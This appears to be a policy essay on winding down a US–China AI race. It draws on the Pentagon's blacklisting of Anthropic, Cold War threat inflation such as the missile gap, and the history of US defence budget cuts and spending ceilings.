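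The designation tested Anthropic's dependence on the Pentagon less severely than Hegseth's order would have. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. If every military contractor had been forced to drop Claude altogether, Anthropic could have lost much of its non-military business, since many large American companies sell to the Pentagon.

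### The military's dependence on its suppliers

Before the dispute, Claude was the only frontier model used in the Pentagon's classified work, where staff accessed it through Palantir's software. Microsoft had built Anthropic's products into services it sold to the Pentagon, and told the court that removing them would bring urgent costs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

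The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June, about fourteen weeks after the removal order, the Pentagon said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the remaining workflows may have been the hardest to move. Even so, replacing a fighter jet or a submarine would take the military far longer. A model is easier to replace because several companies sell similar ones and staff can give most of them the same instructions.

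This reduces the Pentagon's dependence on each supplier but not its dependence on AI. Half a million people now use these tools nearly every day, and the department plans to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. If one company left, its competitors would take over the work, as OpenAI and Google did. The Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to object to a law or treaty that limited all frontier developers at once, because it would have no other supplier to switch to.

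How strongly the Pentagon objected would depend on the limit. If a rule only slowed the training of new models, staff could keep using today's, but officials are already planning around the next generation. Gregory Katsas, one of the judges in the appeal over Anthropic's blacklisting, said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone knew the Pentagon would need the later version.

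However, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department did not have enough computing power to put AI into everything. He wanted staff to choose smaller models where those would do, which would reduce the military's need for the newest ones.

### Whether defence work buys protection

Defence money is too small to explain the AI race. The four Pentagon contracts are worth at most $400 million a year, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about 1,800 times that on capital investment in 2026. If the Pentagon cancelled all four contracts, the companies would build data centres at nearly the same speed. Anthropic also turned down the Pentagon's terms knowing it could lose the work, which a company that depended on military sales could hardly have done.

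But a company may want defence work for reasons other than revenue. Google gave the whole federal government a temporary 71% discount on its office software in 2025, which makes little sense as a way to earn money that year. Discounts commonly help win long-term customers, but they also get officials used to a product and make them sympathetic to its maker. OpenAI says that it works with the Pentagon because the people who defend the country "should have access to the best tools available". A company whose products soldiers use can make the same argument against a limit on AI, and officials may make it on the company's behalf. Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

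But officials held this view before the military depended on the models. The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the White House's AI Action Plan both came before GenAI.mil opened, so the contracts did not create the security argument for fast development, though they could have strengthened it.

The government's power to harm a company probably matters more than the money it pays. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued in March that the danger to Anthropic came from cloud companies and contractors dropping its products, and that losing the $200 million contract was minor by comparison. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer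 relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors in its share-sale prospectus that similar measures could follow. Even an AI company that sells nothing to the military therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

A defence contract does not reliably keep an AI company on good terms with the government. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the classified networks, but the Pentagon blacklisted it anyway. Relations improved because Anthropic had a model that the government wanted. Amodei met senior officials at the White House in April to discuss the model, Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities, and both sides called the meeting productive. Trump said soon afterwards that the company was "shaping up". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk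 but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment".

Anduril and the other drone makers have few civilian customers to fall back on. A cut in military AI spending would threaten their survival, so they would have as much reason to fight it as submarine builders had in the 1990s. The frontier developers could survive without the Pentagon's money, and they would probably save their lobbying for rules on training and selling their models.

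## How to tell whether a threat has declined when suppliers help describe it

Before a government winds down a race, its officials have to agree that the rival has become less dangerous. Many of the people they would ask have something to lose if the threat has declined. AI companies know more than almost anyone about how Chinese models compare with American ones, but they also sell the systems a government would buy in response. In the Cold War, the US Air Force helped estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had while asking Congress to fund more American missiles.

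### How coalitions come to exaggerate threats

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder tried to explain why great powers so often damaged themselves by expanding too far. He studied Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and traced their policies to groups with narrow interests in empire, military spending or protection from foreign trade. In Germany before the First World War, heavy industry wanted orders for warships and landowners wanted tariffs on grain. Neither could win alone, so each supported the other's demand, a trade that political scientists call logrolling. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia.

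A coalition like this cannot easily tell voters that it wants contracts, so it argues that the nation's survival depends on its programme. The politicians who hold the coalition together repeat the argument. Snyder found that people who made such arguments often came to believe them, as did much of the public. Sincerity is therefore a poor test of whether a claim about a threat is accurate.

One possible warning sign is the "paper tiger" image that Snyder describes, in which an enemy is bent on destroying the country but too weak or timid to resist it. For example, Ishiwara Kanji, a Japanese colonel who helped start the occupation of Manchuria, thought the United States was rapacious and war with it was inevitable. Yet he expected the Americans to stand by while Japan conquered the resources it needed to fight them.

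The main alternative to Snyder's theory is that leaders make honest mistakes. Better intelligence can correct such mistakes, but a coalition has reasons to ignore that intelligence. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, which builds on Olson's work, predicts that people whose income depends on a threat may exaggerate it more as it fades, because that income is then in danger. They can do this without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how unlikely it is. Arms makers usually say little about foreign enemies, because their interest is obvious, and leave the subject to officers, legislators and experts they fund. AI executives have been much more willing to discuss foreign enemies themselves.

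### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they counted only 10 to 25, and later decided even that was too high. The February 1960 projection was at least five times the real number.

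Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed these errors in a 1968 account included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies could not see most of Soviet territory, so they did not take a lack of evidence for missile bases to mean that there were none. They also expected a large, steady build-up of ICBMs, much faster than Soviet leaders had probably approved. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too important for them to refuse.

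The agencies' disagreements matched their interests. Air Force intelligence often put the number of launchers higher than the joint estimate, and Army intelligence often put it lower. The Air Force stood to get most of the money for a missile race, partly at the Army's expense. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, some of them from industry. Stoertz gives no sign that they pushed the figures up, so the episode is better evidence about military customers than about their suppliers.

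Honest error also played a large part, since the CIA didn't sell missiles and still got the number wrong. Better assumptions would have helped even before better evidence arrived. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer on ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. In April 1960 an American working group led by an Army major reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, but the official projection stayed roughly the same until after the November presidential election.

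The estimates were secret, but their conclusions became public, and both supporters and critics of President Eisenhower used them. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. According to Military Wiki, the CIA's director had briefed him that July on how much the estimates differed. In early 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, examined photographs from the new Corona spy satellites. Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to spot, but the photographs showed none. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large-scale building effort.

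Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* points out that the gap in missile programmes favoured the United States. By then Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in response to the Soviet launches. The new estimate helped officials to rationalise those programmes in 1962 and 1963, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Soviets began to deploy a second generation of ICBMs. Agreement about the facts did not undo the build-up that the error had started.

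### Two regional wars in place of the Soviet Union

In April 1991, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an interviewer that he was "running out of demons". By the time the Soviet Union dissolved that December, the old threat had clearly shrunk, and military planners needed another way to decide how large the armed forces should be.

Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's first defence secretary, argued in his *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993) that the United States should be able to win two major regional wars that broke out at nearly the same time. The main examples were an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea. Planners assumed that an enemy in such a war might have 400,000 to 750,000 troops and 2,000 to 4,000 tanks. They concluded that the United States would need four or five Army divisions, ten Air Force fighter wings and four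 or five aircraft carriers to defeat it.

Doubling that force gives about ten divisions, twenty wings and eight to ten carriers. Aspin settled on ten active divisions, twenty wings including reserves, and twelve carriers including one in reserve. He said the extra carriers were needed to keep ships stationed abroad in peacetime. The Army had eighteen active divisions in 1990, so the standard allowed a real cut, and the defence budget fell too.

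The number of wars mattered more than any fact about Iraq or North Korea. Aspin had considered a cheaper plan, "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding the enemy in the other. He dropped it after critics called it "win-lose-lose". As a congressman, he had written that the many separate decisions behind military spending had "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

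There was a serious case for preparing for two wars, because a second aggressor might attack while the United States was busy with the first. In June 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea, and in October it rushed troops to Kuwait when Iraqi forces moved towards the border. But Iraq had lost much of its army in 1991, and two full-scale invasions at once were unlikely. An intelligence agency could count Soviet forces and see whether they had grown or shrunk. Under a two-war standard, planners assume the size of the threat, so the assumed threat can stay the same while the enemies grow weaker. The Pentagon kept the standard in its next major review, in 1997.

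### Who promoted the race with China

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the idea of an AI race between the United States and China spread in Washington from 2017 to 2025. It compares what companies, investors and officials said about China with the policies they wanted and the money and jobs that connected them. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who co-wrote the paper, gives the main findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

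The fear dates from 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Other companies and institutions then used the race to argue for very different policies.

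| Who invoked the race | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | 2018 | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Around 2019 to 2023 | More military spending on AI |
| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2021 | More public money for AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Anthropic's Dario Amodei | 2024 onwards | Tighter controls on chip exports to China |
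| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Freedom to sell chips abroad, including to China |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal. Nvidia cited the same rivalry to argue that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic cited it to argue for withholding that technology. Because the rivalry can be used to support opposite policies, how often companies cite it is little evidence that the threat is large.

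At Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, company witnesses also invoked China in a way that made strict rules look un-American as well as slow. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the head of a small AI firm who cautioned senators against adopting China's regulations.

*When the Chips are Down* shows who made the argument and what they stood to gain. It is harder to show that the argument changed policy, because many officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The researchers were not neutral either. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race largely "a fiction" in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for two of the research institutes that shaped the export controls. Liu discloses this, and her article criticises the funder's side of the debate as well as the others.

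### The case that the threat is real

Chinese AI is good, regardless of who benefits from saying so. Abiri, who opposes the race argument, cites a Stanford finding that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. American export controls made advanced chips more expensive and harder to get for Chinese developers, who adapted by using permitted chips and more efficient models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip argues in *The Great AI Game* that the contest is winner-takes-all for these two countries.

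Many people who talk about a race also believe in it. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere, and Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that some people in both countries see a race. Sincerity proves little on Snyder's account, but it does rule out the idea that talk of a race is only a sales campaign.

The export controls are the hardest case to explain with a theory based on suppliers' interests, because they cost Nvidia, the largest supplier, a great deal of business. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article in The Cairo Review by Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces them partly to researchers worried about AI safety. These researchers saw computing hardware as a practical place to control dangerous AI, whoever was building it. Around 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China. Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect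 storm for safety catastrophes". Logrolling partly explains the controls, since people who feared AI and people who feared China could support the same policy. But those who feared AI would have wanted limits on chips even if nobody had profited from the limits.

Some arguments for the controls resemble Snyder's paper tiger. In 2024 Amodei described a strategy in which democracies would scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' chips and eventually offer them a share of the benefits on democratic terms. China would have to be dangerous enough to justify the effort but willing to accept second place. This is possible, since China is weak in advanced chips. Triolo thinks Beijing would be more likely to retaliate, perhaps against Taiwan, where most of the chips are made.

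### What would count as a decline

An AI race may never have a moment like the Soviet collapse. Even the definition of winning has changed. Officials under Biden worried that China would reach AGI first, but some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That definition makes the race a contest for market share, which has no natural end.

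The security argument for racing to AGI depends on three claims: China can build the most capable systems, it is trying to build them first, and whoever does so will gain lasting dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that officials put the chance of the first at 80%, the chance of the second at 50% if the first is true, and the chance of the third at 40% if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. If new evidence lowered the second figure to 10%, the total would fall to about 3%, even if Chinese models were as good as before. A count of impressive Chinese models therefore cannot settle whether the threat has declined. Lesser dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, would need separate estimates.

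| Sign of a decline | How outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models fall further behind | Run unpublished tests on models that anyone can download | Developers may keep their best models private |
| China's share of the world's AI compute falls | Chip sales, power use, satellite photographs of data centres | A photograph does not show what the chips are doing |
| Beijing does not gather compute into one national project | Government purchases, company accounts, intelligence | A secret project could use ordinary cloud services |
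| Chinese money keeps going to everyday applications | Official plans and investment records | Plans can change faster than factories |
| Leads in AI prove short-lived | Time how long rivals take to match each advance | Past leads may not predict the effect of superintelligence |

Some of these signs already suggest a smaller threat than the race argument assumes. China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. However, the narrowing performance gap suggests a larger threat.

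Officials would have to set the thresholds before the results came in. Liu and Widder found that American officials treated DeepSeek's success with weakened Nvidia chips as a reason for tighter export controls. If DeepSeek had failed, the same officials could have said that the controls were working and should stay. A usable rule might be that the threat has declined if Chinese models trail American models by at least eighteen months for three years running and Beijing has not centralised compute. Officials would also have to keep using the same measure. The Stanford percentages come from users' votes between pairs of answers, and they can't easily be converted into the six-to-nine-month American lead that Dan Wang estimated.

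AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Any Chinese lag could also depend on the export controls and disappear when they ended. Officials might reasonably want to slow down instead because nobody can control the systems they are building, and then they would not need to show that China had become less dangerous.

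### Who could certify it

Whoever certifies that a threat has declined must see the evidence and must not gain more from one answer than from the other. The CIA meets this standard better than an armed service does because its job is to be right about foreign countries, but it works for a president who may have promised to win the race. Its missile estimates at least recorded dissents from those who thought the figures too high and those who thought them too low. Analysts preparing a similar estimate for AI could be required to give a high and a low figure and allowed to answer that they do not know, as Kent would have liked.

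Competing suppliers can check some of each other's claims. Nvidia has reason to look for evidence that export controls fail, and Anthropic for evidence that they work, much as the Army and the Air Force disagreed about missiles. But neither company gains much by finding that China is not racing. Taxpayers might, but by Olson's logic they will not pay for the research, because each would gain too little. A government would have to fund it and bar the researchers from owning AI shares or moving straight into jobs at AI companies.

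Allies without a leading AI company of their own could provide a second opinion, as British analysts could have done on Soviet ICBMs. Government institutes that test AI models have the skills to do this, though they often need the developers' permission to examine the newest models.

An agreement between the United States and China would need findings that both accepted. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) treats the organization as a bid for dominance, and the United States is unlikely to trust its findings. Chatham House considers inspection equally difficult, because China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training, and the United States prefers to shield its industry from any regulation. The United States can study satellite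 photographs and downloaded models without China's permission, so the first findings would probably have to be based on those.

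## Cutting the defence budget and keeping it down

Congress began cutting the American defence budget in 1985, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower and no official body had concluded that it had become less dangerous. The cuts continued until 1998, by which time the Pentagon had lost about a third of its budget, a third of its troops and two-thirds of its funding for new weapons.

### The size of the cut

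The figures for money and troops below come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). Those for industry jobs come from the FY 2002 edition (2001), because the Pentagon later dropped that column. The money figures are budget authority in 2025 prices. Budget authority is the permission Congress gives to sign contracts and pay staff. The years are fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

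| | 1985 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Pentagon budget | $799 billion | $516 billion | −35% |
| Procurement | $235 billion | $80 billion | −66% |
| Military pay | $227 billion | $154 billion | −32% |
| Research and development | $78 billion | $66 billion | −15% |
| Operations and maintenance | $226 billion | $199 billion | −12% |
| Active-duty troops | 2.21 million | 1.47 million | −33% |
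| Defence-industry jobs | 2.98 million | 2.18 million | −27% |

The cut reached arms companies late. They were still hiring in 1987, when the industry employed 3.6 million people, but by 1998 it had lost 1.4 million jobs, or about 40%. Spending on operations and maintenance, which covers training, fuel, repairs and the running of bases, fell much less than the number of troops. It was roughly a third higher per active-duty member in 1998 than in 1985.

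### Why procurement fell furthest

Procurement, the part of the budget that buys equipment, was cut first. It fell by 29% between 1985 and 1990, while spending on military pay stayed the same. A government can order fewer tanks without dismissing anyone on its own payroll, but it has to keep paying the soldiers it employs.

For *Strategy, Forces and Budgets*, Snider (1993) interviewed the officials and officers who planned the cuts. He found that the Army reduced procurement and research in its 1990 and 1991 budgets to avoid breaking up units. It was waiting for a treaty that would limit forces in Europe, and it had designed much of its new equipment to fight a Soviet army that was already pulling back. An internal study had also advised it not to cut more than 35,000 soldiers a year. The Air Force gave up fighter wings instead to keep paying for new aircraft, though it slowed those programmes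 too. When the large force cuts came, the Army lost 114,000 soldiers in 1992 alone, more than three times the number the study had advised as a maximum.

A shrinking force also needs very few new weapons for a while. Suppose an army has 1,000 tanks that each last twenty years, so it buys 50 a year to replace the ones that wear out. If it decides to keep only 700, it can stop buying tanks for six years and let the oldest 300 retire. A 30% cut in the force therefore allows a temporary 100% cut in purchases, but then the army must buy 35 tanks a year. The American services had a large stock of new equipment, because their procurement budget had more than doubled between 1980 and 1985. Procurement was therefore likely to rise again once that equipment wore out, even without a new enemy.

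Contractors continued to receive payments for earlier orders after Congress cut new ones. Congress approves the full price of a ship or aircraft at the start, and the Pentagon pays it out over several years, or as many as ten for an aircraft carrier. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001* shows that in 1994 the Pentagon received $44 billion of new procurement authority but paid out $60 billion. Payments exceeded new authority every year from 1992 to 1998, by $67 billion in total. The delay gave firms time to adjust, and most of the layoffs came some time after legislators had voted for the cuts.

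Research spending fell much less, because research costs less than production and the planners wanted to keep a technological lead in case Russia became a threat again.

### The decisions from 1985 to 1993

In December 1985 Congress passed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. It set deficit targets that fell each year and ordered automatic cuts, called sequestration, if the government missed one. Adjusted for inflation, defence spending fell in 1986 and in every year until 1998. Before he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in October 1989, Colin Powell told Army colleagues that public support for high military spending had begun to fade around 1986. He blamed the national debt, trade problems and procurement scandals, and said Congress had turned to cuts before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made any difference.

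Early in 1989 the Joint Chiefs asked the new president, George H. W. Bush, for budget growth of 2% a year above inflation. He gave them none for the first year and small increases after that. In the autumn Powell had his staff start planning a smaller force. Snider reports that he asked them to start from the question "What will it take for the United States to remain a superpower" once the Cold War was over, rather than from a particular enemy. The resulting plan, called the base force, would cut conventional forces by about a quarter by 1995. Army divisions would fall from 28 to 18 and warships from 545 to 451.

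Congress wanted to move faster than the administration, which in January 1990 sent it a budget for 1991 that still rested on Cold War assumptions. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called the budget "seriously out of date". His Senate counterpart, Sam Nunn, gave four speeches proposing his own military strategy and a cut of $16–18 billion. Senior officials told Snider they feared Congress would take control of the reductions unless they produced a plan quickly.

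By the spring the deficit was heading for $131 billion more than forecast, partly because the government had to rescue failed savings banks. The 1985 law would have required automatic cuts of 25% in defence and 38% in domestic programmes. Neither party would accept that, so they negotiated. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, offered the 25% cut in forces and said it would save about 10% of the budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the saving at 17–27%. The Pentagon's budget fell by 22% over the five years to 1995.

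The negotiations ended in October 1990 with the Budget Enforcement Act, which replaced rigid deficit targets with spending ceilings. Defence, foreign affairs and domestic programmes had separate ceilings for 1991 to 1993 and a shared one for 1994 and 1995. While the separate ceilings lasted, Congress could not cut defence to pay for domestic programmes. Legislators who wanted money for schools or housing therefore had less reason to seek defence cuts, and Pentagon planners knew roughly how much they would receive for those three years.

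Bill Clinton then made further cuts, though smaller than he had planned. Bush's last plan, in January 1992, gave the Pentagon $275 billion for 1997. Clinton's first plan reduced that to $233 billion, but the Pentagon eventually received $258 billion. From 1994 to 1997, Clinton had proposed to spend $111 billion less than Bush had planned, but the actual difference was $64 billion. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, and changes in the inflation forecast explain part of the gap.

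### Deficits and the declining threat

A third of the drawdown in the US defence budget had taken place by the 1990 budget, and that fiscal year began five weeks before the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. The Pentagon received $293 billion for 1990, 22% less than the $375 billion Ronald Reagan's administration had planned in February 1986. The collapse of the Soviet bloc cannot explain that shortfall.

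The early cuts were getting smaller. According to the Congressional Research Service, US spending on national defence, which includes nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon, fell by 4.0% in 1986 and by only 1.3% in 1989. After the Berlin Wall opened, the cuts grew again, to about 5% a year from 1991 to 1993 and 8.4% in 1994. These figures leave out the costs of the 1991 Gulf War.

By a simple estimate, deficit pressure accounts for between about a third and almost four-fifths of the fall in the Pentagon's budget, depending on what Congress would have done after 1990 had the Soviet Union stayed strong. The lower figure assumes that Congress would have stopped cutting, and the higher figure that it would have kept cutting at the 1985 to 1990 average of 2.4% a year. Neither figure is a firm limit, because some legislators already thought the Soviet threat was fading in the late 1980s, and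 because the procurement scandals had also reduced support for the Pentagon.

The end of the cuts is further evidence that the deficit mattered. The federal budget moved into surplus in 1998, and defence spending rose the following year, although no rival comparable to the Soviet Union had appeared. But a deficit alone was not enough to bring cuts, since the government raised military spending in the early 1980s while running large deficits. Most likely, the deficit forced Congress to look for cuts, and the Soviet collapse made defence the easiest place to find them.

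Much of the peace dividend, the money that citizens expect to get back when a conflict ends, went into reducing the deficit. Defence spending fell from 5.6% of GDP in 1989 to 3.1% in 1998, while total federal spending fell from 21.2% to 19.1%. As a share of GDP, about four-fifths of the defence saving was matched by a smaller overall budget. The rest helped to cover pensions and health care, which grew faster than the economy. According to a study from the U.S. Army War College, governments often cut military and social spending together in periods of austerity, so a smaller army does not necessarily lead to larger welfare programmes.

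### The drawdowns after Korea and Vietnam

The United States had cut its military twice before during the Cold War, after the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The totals fell to almost the same level each time.

| Drawdown | Budget at the peak | Budget at the low | Fall | Procurement at the low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1952–1955 | $870 billion | $496 billion | 43% | $78 billion |
| Vietnam, 1968–1975 | $742 billion | $505 billion | 32% | $79 billion |
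| Cold War, 1985–1998 | $799 billion | $516 billion | 35% | $80 billion |

The first two drawdowns were faster, largely because the Pentagon no longer had to pay for a war. In the 1990s it had to shrink a peacetime force. The Gulf War interrupted the cuts only briefly, and allied governments contributed $48 billion in cash towards its cost.

In 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the United States spent $262 billion on defence in constant prices. The Korean War roughly doubled peacetime spending, to about $500 billion, and spending did not return to its 1950 level after the Cold War ended.

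The similar totals bought different forces, though. The United States had 2.9 million active troops in 1955 and half as many in 1998, but each soldier in 1998 had more expensive equipment, training and support. Higher wages do not explain why a similar budget supported fewer troops, because pay rises count as inflation in the Pentagon's price index.

### How far the lobby lost

The prediction that a lobby can protect the whole defence budget was wrong for these years. Procurement fell by two-thirds and the industry lost 1.4 million jobs, which an industrial lobby strong enough to keep total spending level would have prevented. The armed services also failed to get the growth that the Joint Chiefs had asked for.

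But the lobby arguably lost only what it had gained under Reagan. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2000 that actual defence spending was still almost equal to the average for peacetime years of the Cold War. Similarly, in the Pentagon's tables, its 1998 budget was only 5% below the average for 1955 to 1965 and 2% below the average for 1974 to 1980, when the United States still faced the Soviet army in Germany. If spending simply followed the threat, it should have fallen well below those levels.

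How much weight this deserves depends on whether defence spending is measured in real terms or as a share of GDP. Real spending is the better measure for this purpose, because a threat does not double when the economy of the country facing it doubles. But a richer country can support the same army with less strain, and defence took a smaller share of GDP in the late 1990s than at any time since before the Second World War.

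It is harder to show that contractors were responsible for the floor. Snider attributes the decisions to changes abroad, the deficit, pressure from Congress and Powell's personal authority, and he hardly mentions arms companies. The people he interviewed had reason to describe their choices as strategy, so their silence about industry proves little. Still, Powell's question about remaining a superpower could have led to a large force without lobbying. The services also protected themselves. Air Force planners thought conventional forces could shrink by 40% over seven or eight years. One of the chiefs said they supported a 25% cut because Congress would have accepted an offer of 40% and asked for more.

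The clearest sign of local protection is how the reserves were treated. These are part-time soldiers whose units are spread across the country. In 1992 Congress refused to let the administration cut them as it wanted, which Snider describes as the only major change to the plan. Between 1989 and 2000 the number of active troops fell by 35% and reservists by 26%. The active Army lost eight of its eighteen divisions, and the reserves lost two of their ten. Politics does not explain the whole difference, because reserves are cheaper and there was a military case for keeping them as a hedge. But the pattern fits the third prediction, in which total spending falls while well-connected parts survive.

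Voting on a spending ceiling may have helped those who wanted cuts. A ceiling doesn't specify which factories or bases will be cut, so no town can be sure that it will lose. Congress settles how much the Pentagon must save before the Pentagon decides which programmes to end.

### The increases before September 2001

Spending began to recover before there was a new war. In February 1999 Clinton planned to spend $48 billion more on defence from 2000 to 2003 than he had planned a year earlier. The Pentagon's budget rose by 4.9% after inflation in 1999 and by 1.7% in 2000. Procurement rose by 23% between 1997 and 2000, as the services began to replace equipment from the 1980s.

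The tables that the Department of Defense published in August 2001 showed the budget falling by 1.3% that year. Recent tables show growth of 6.3%, but they include money that Congress added after the August edition. That edition also included George W. Bush's request for 2002, made before the attacks of 11 September, which would have raised the budget by 8% after inflation. The wars that followed the attacks took the budget past its 1985 peak by 2006 and to almost twice its 1998 level by 2008.

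The total budget was a quarter below its 1981 to 1985 average only in 1997 and 1998, well short of the ten years that a wind-down has to last. Procurement did stay down long enough, remaining at least a quarter below its average for the same period for fourteen years, from 1991 to 2004. Congress could restore money within a few years, but it never rebuilt the large standing force, and the number of active troops has been at least a quarter below its earlier average since 1995.

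### The Budget Control Act of 2011

After the financial crisis of 2008, annual deficits passed $1 trillion. Republicans in Congress would not raise the limit on government borrowing without spending cuts, which led to the Budget Control Act of August 2011. The Act set separate ceilings on defence and domestic spending for ten years. A committee from both parties was supposed to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. If it failed, the ceilings would drop automatically to a level that both parties disliked. The committee failed, and the defence ceiling for 2013 dropped from $546 billion to $492 billion.

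Congress then raised the defence ceiling for every year from 2013 to 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Budget and the Budget Control Act* (2019) lists the changes. The automatic reductions, which were the punishment for failing to agree, would have taken a total of $494 billion from defence over those nine years, but Congress restored $439 billion of it, or 89%. The final ceilings came to $5.27 trillion, only about 1% less than the limits Congress had first chosen.

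Those totals leave out war funding, which the law exempted. Belasco explained in *War Funding and the Budget Control Act* (2015) that Congress could use the exemption by designating money for "Overseas Contingency Operations" account by account. In 2015 the House of Representatives voted to move $38 billion of ordinary operating money into that category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending and the Budget Control Act Limits* (2015). The White House threatened a veto. The budget deal later that year raised the ceilings for two years and added $8 billion of war funding for defence, the think tank CSIS reports. Lawrence Korb, a defence official under Reagan, concluded that higher ceilings and the use of war money for regular activities had weakened the law.

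The ceilings had an effect at first. The Pentagon's budget, including war funding, fell by 24% after inflation between 2010 and 2015, although much of the drop came from having fewer troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. It then rose by 16% over the next five years. James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary, said the ceilings, together with late and unpredictable budgets, had harmed military readiness more than any enemy in the field.

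### Why some ceilings held

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings failed because it set a target for the deficit, which Congress could not control. A recession or a bank rescue could raise the deficit by more than legislators could reasonably cut in a year. The law's threat of automatic cuts was still useful in 1990, when it led both parties to negotiate.

The 1990 ceiling applied to money that Congress controlled directly. It lasted three years, and the Pentagon already had a plan for a force that would cost roughly that much. The Pentagon had no such plan for the lower ceilings in the 2011 law, because Congress had meant them as a threat. The 2011 law also ran for ten years, so it had to survive five Congresses whose members had not all voted for it.

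In the early 1990s, separate ceilings for defence and domestic spending stopped supporters of domestic programmes from taking money out of defence. But after 2011, legislators who wanted more for defence and those who wanted more for domestic programmes could both get the increases they wanted by raising the two ceilings together. The deals gave each side equal increases until 2018, when defence got more. This was the kind of logrolling that Snyder found in older empires, and the future taxpayers who would repay the debt were not represented in the negotiations.

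Both laws exempted emergencies, but only the 2011 law operated alongside a large war account that Congress renewed every year. However, the 1990 ceiling was also easier to keep. The Soviet Union dissolved a year after Congress passed it, and by 1993 Congress was approving $281 billion for national defence under a ceiling of about $292 billion. Because legislators had little desire to exceed that ceiling, the 2011 law is better evidence of what happens when many of them do want to exceed a limit.

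### Spending that Congress does not fund

All these laws applied to money that Congress has to approve each year. If it approves nothing, the Pentagon cannot sign new contracts. Congress could use the same method on the Pentagon's purchases of drones and AI models, but not on privately funded data centres. Only lenders and shareholders can refuse to fund those, and they would do so to protect their returns.

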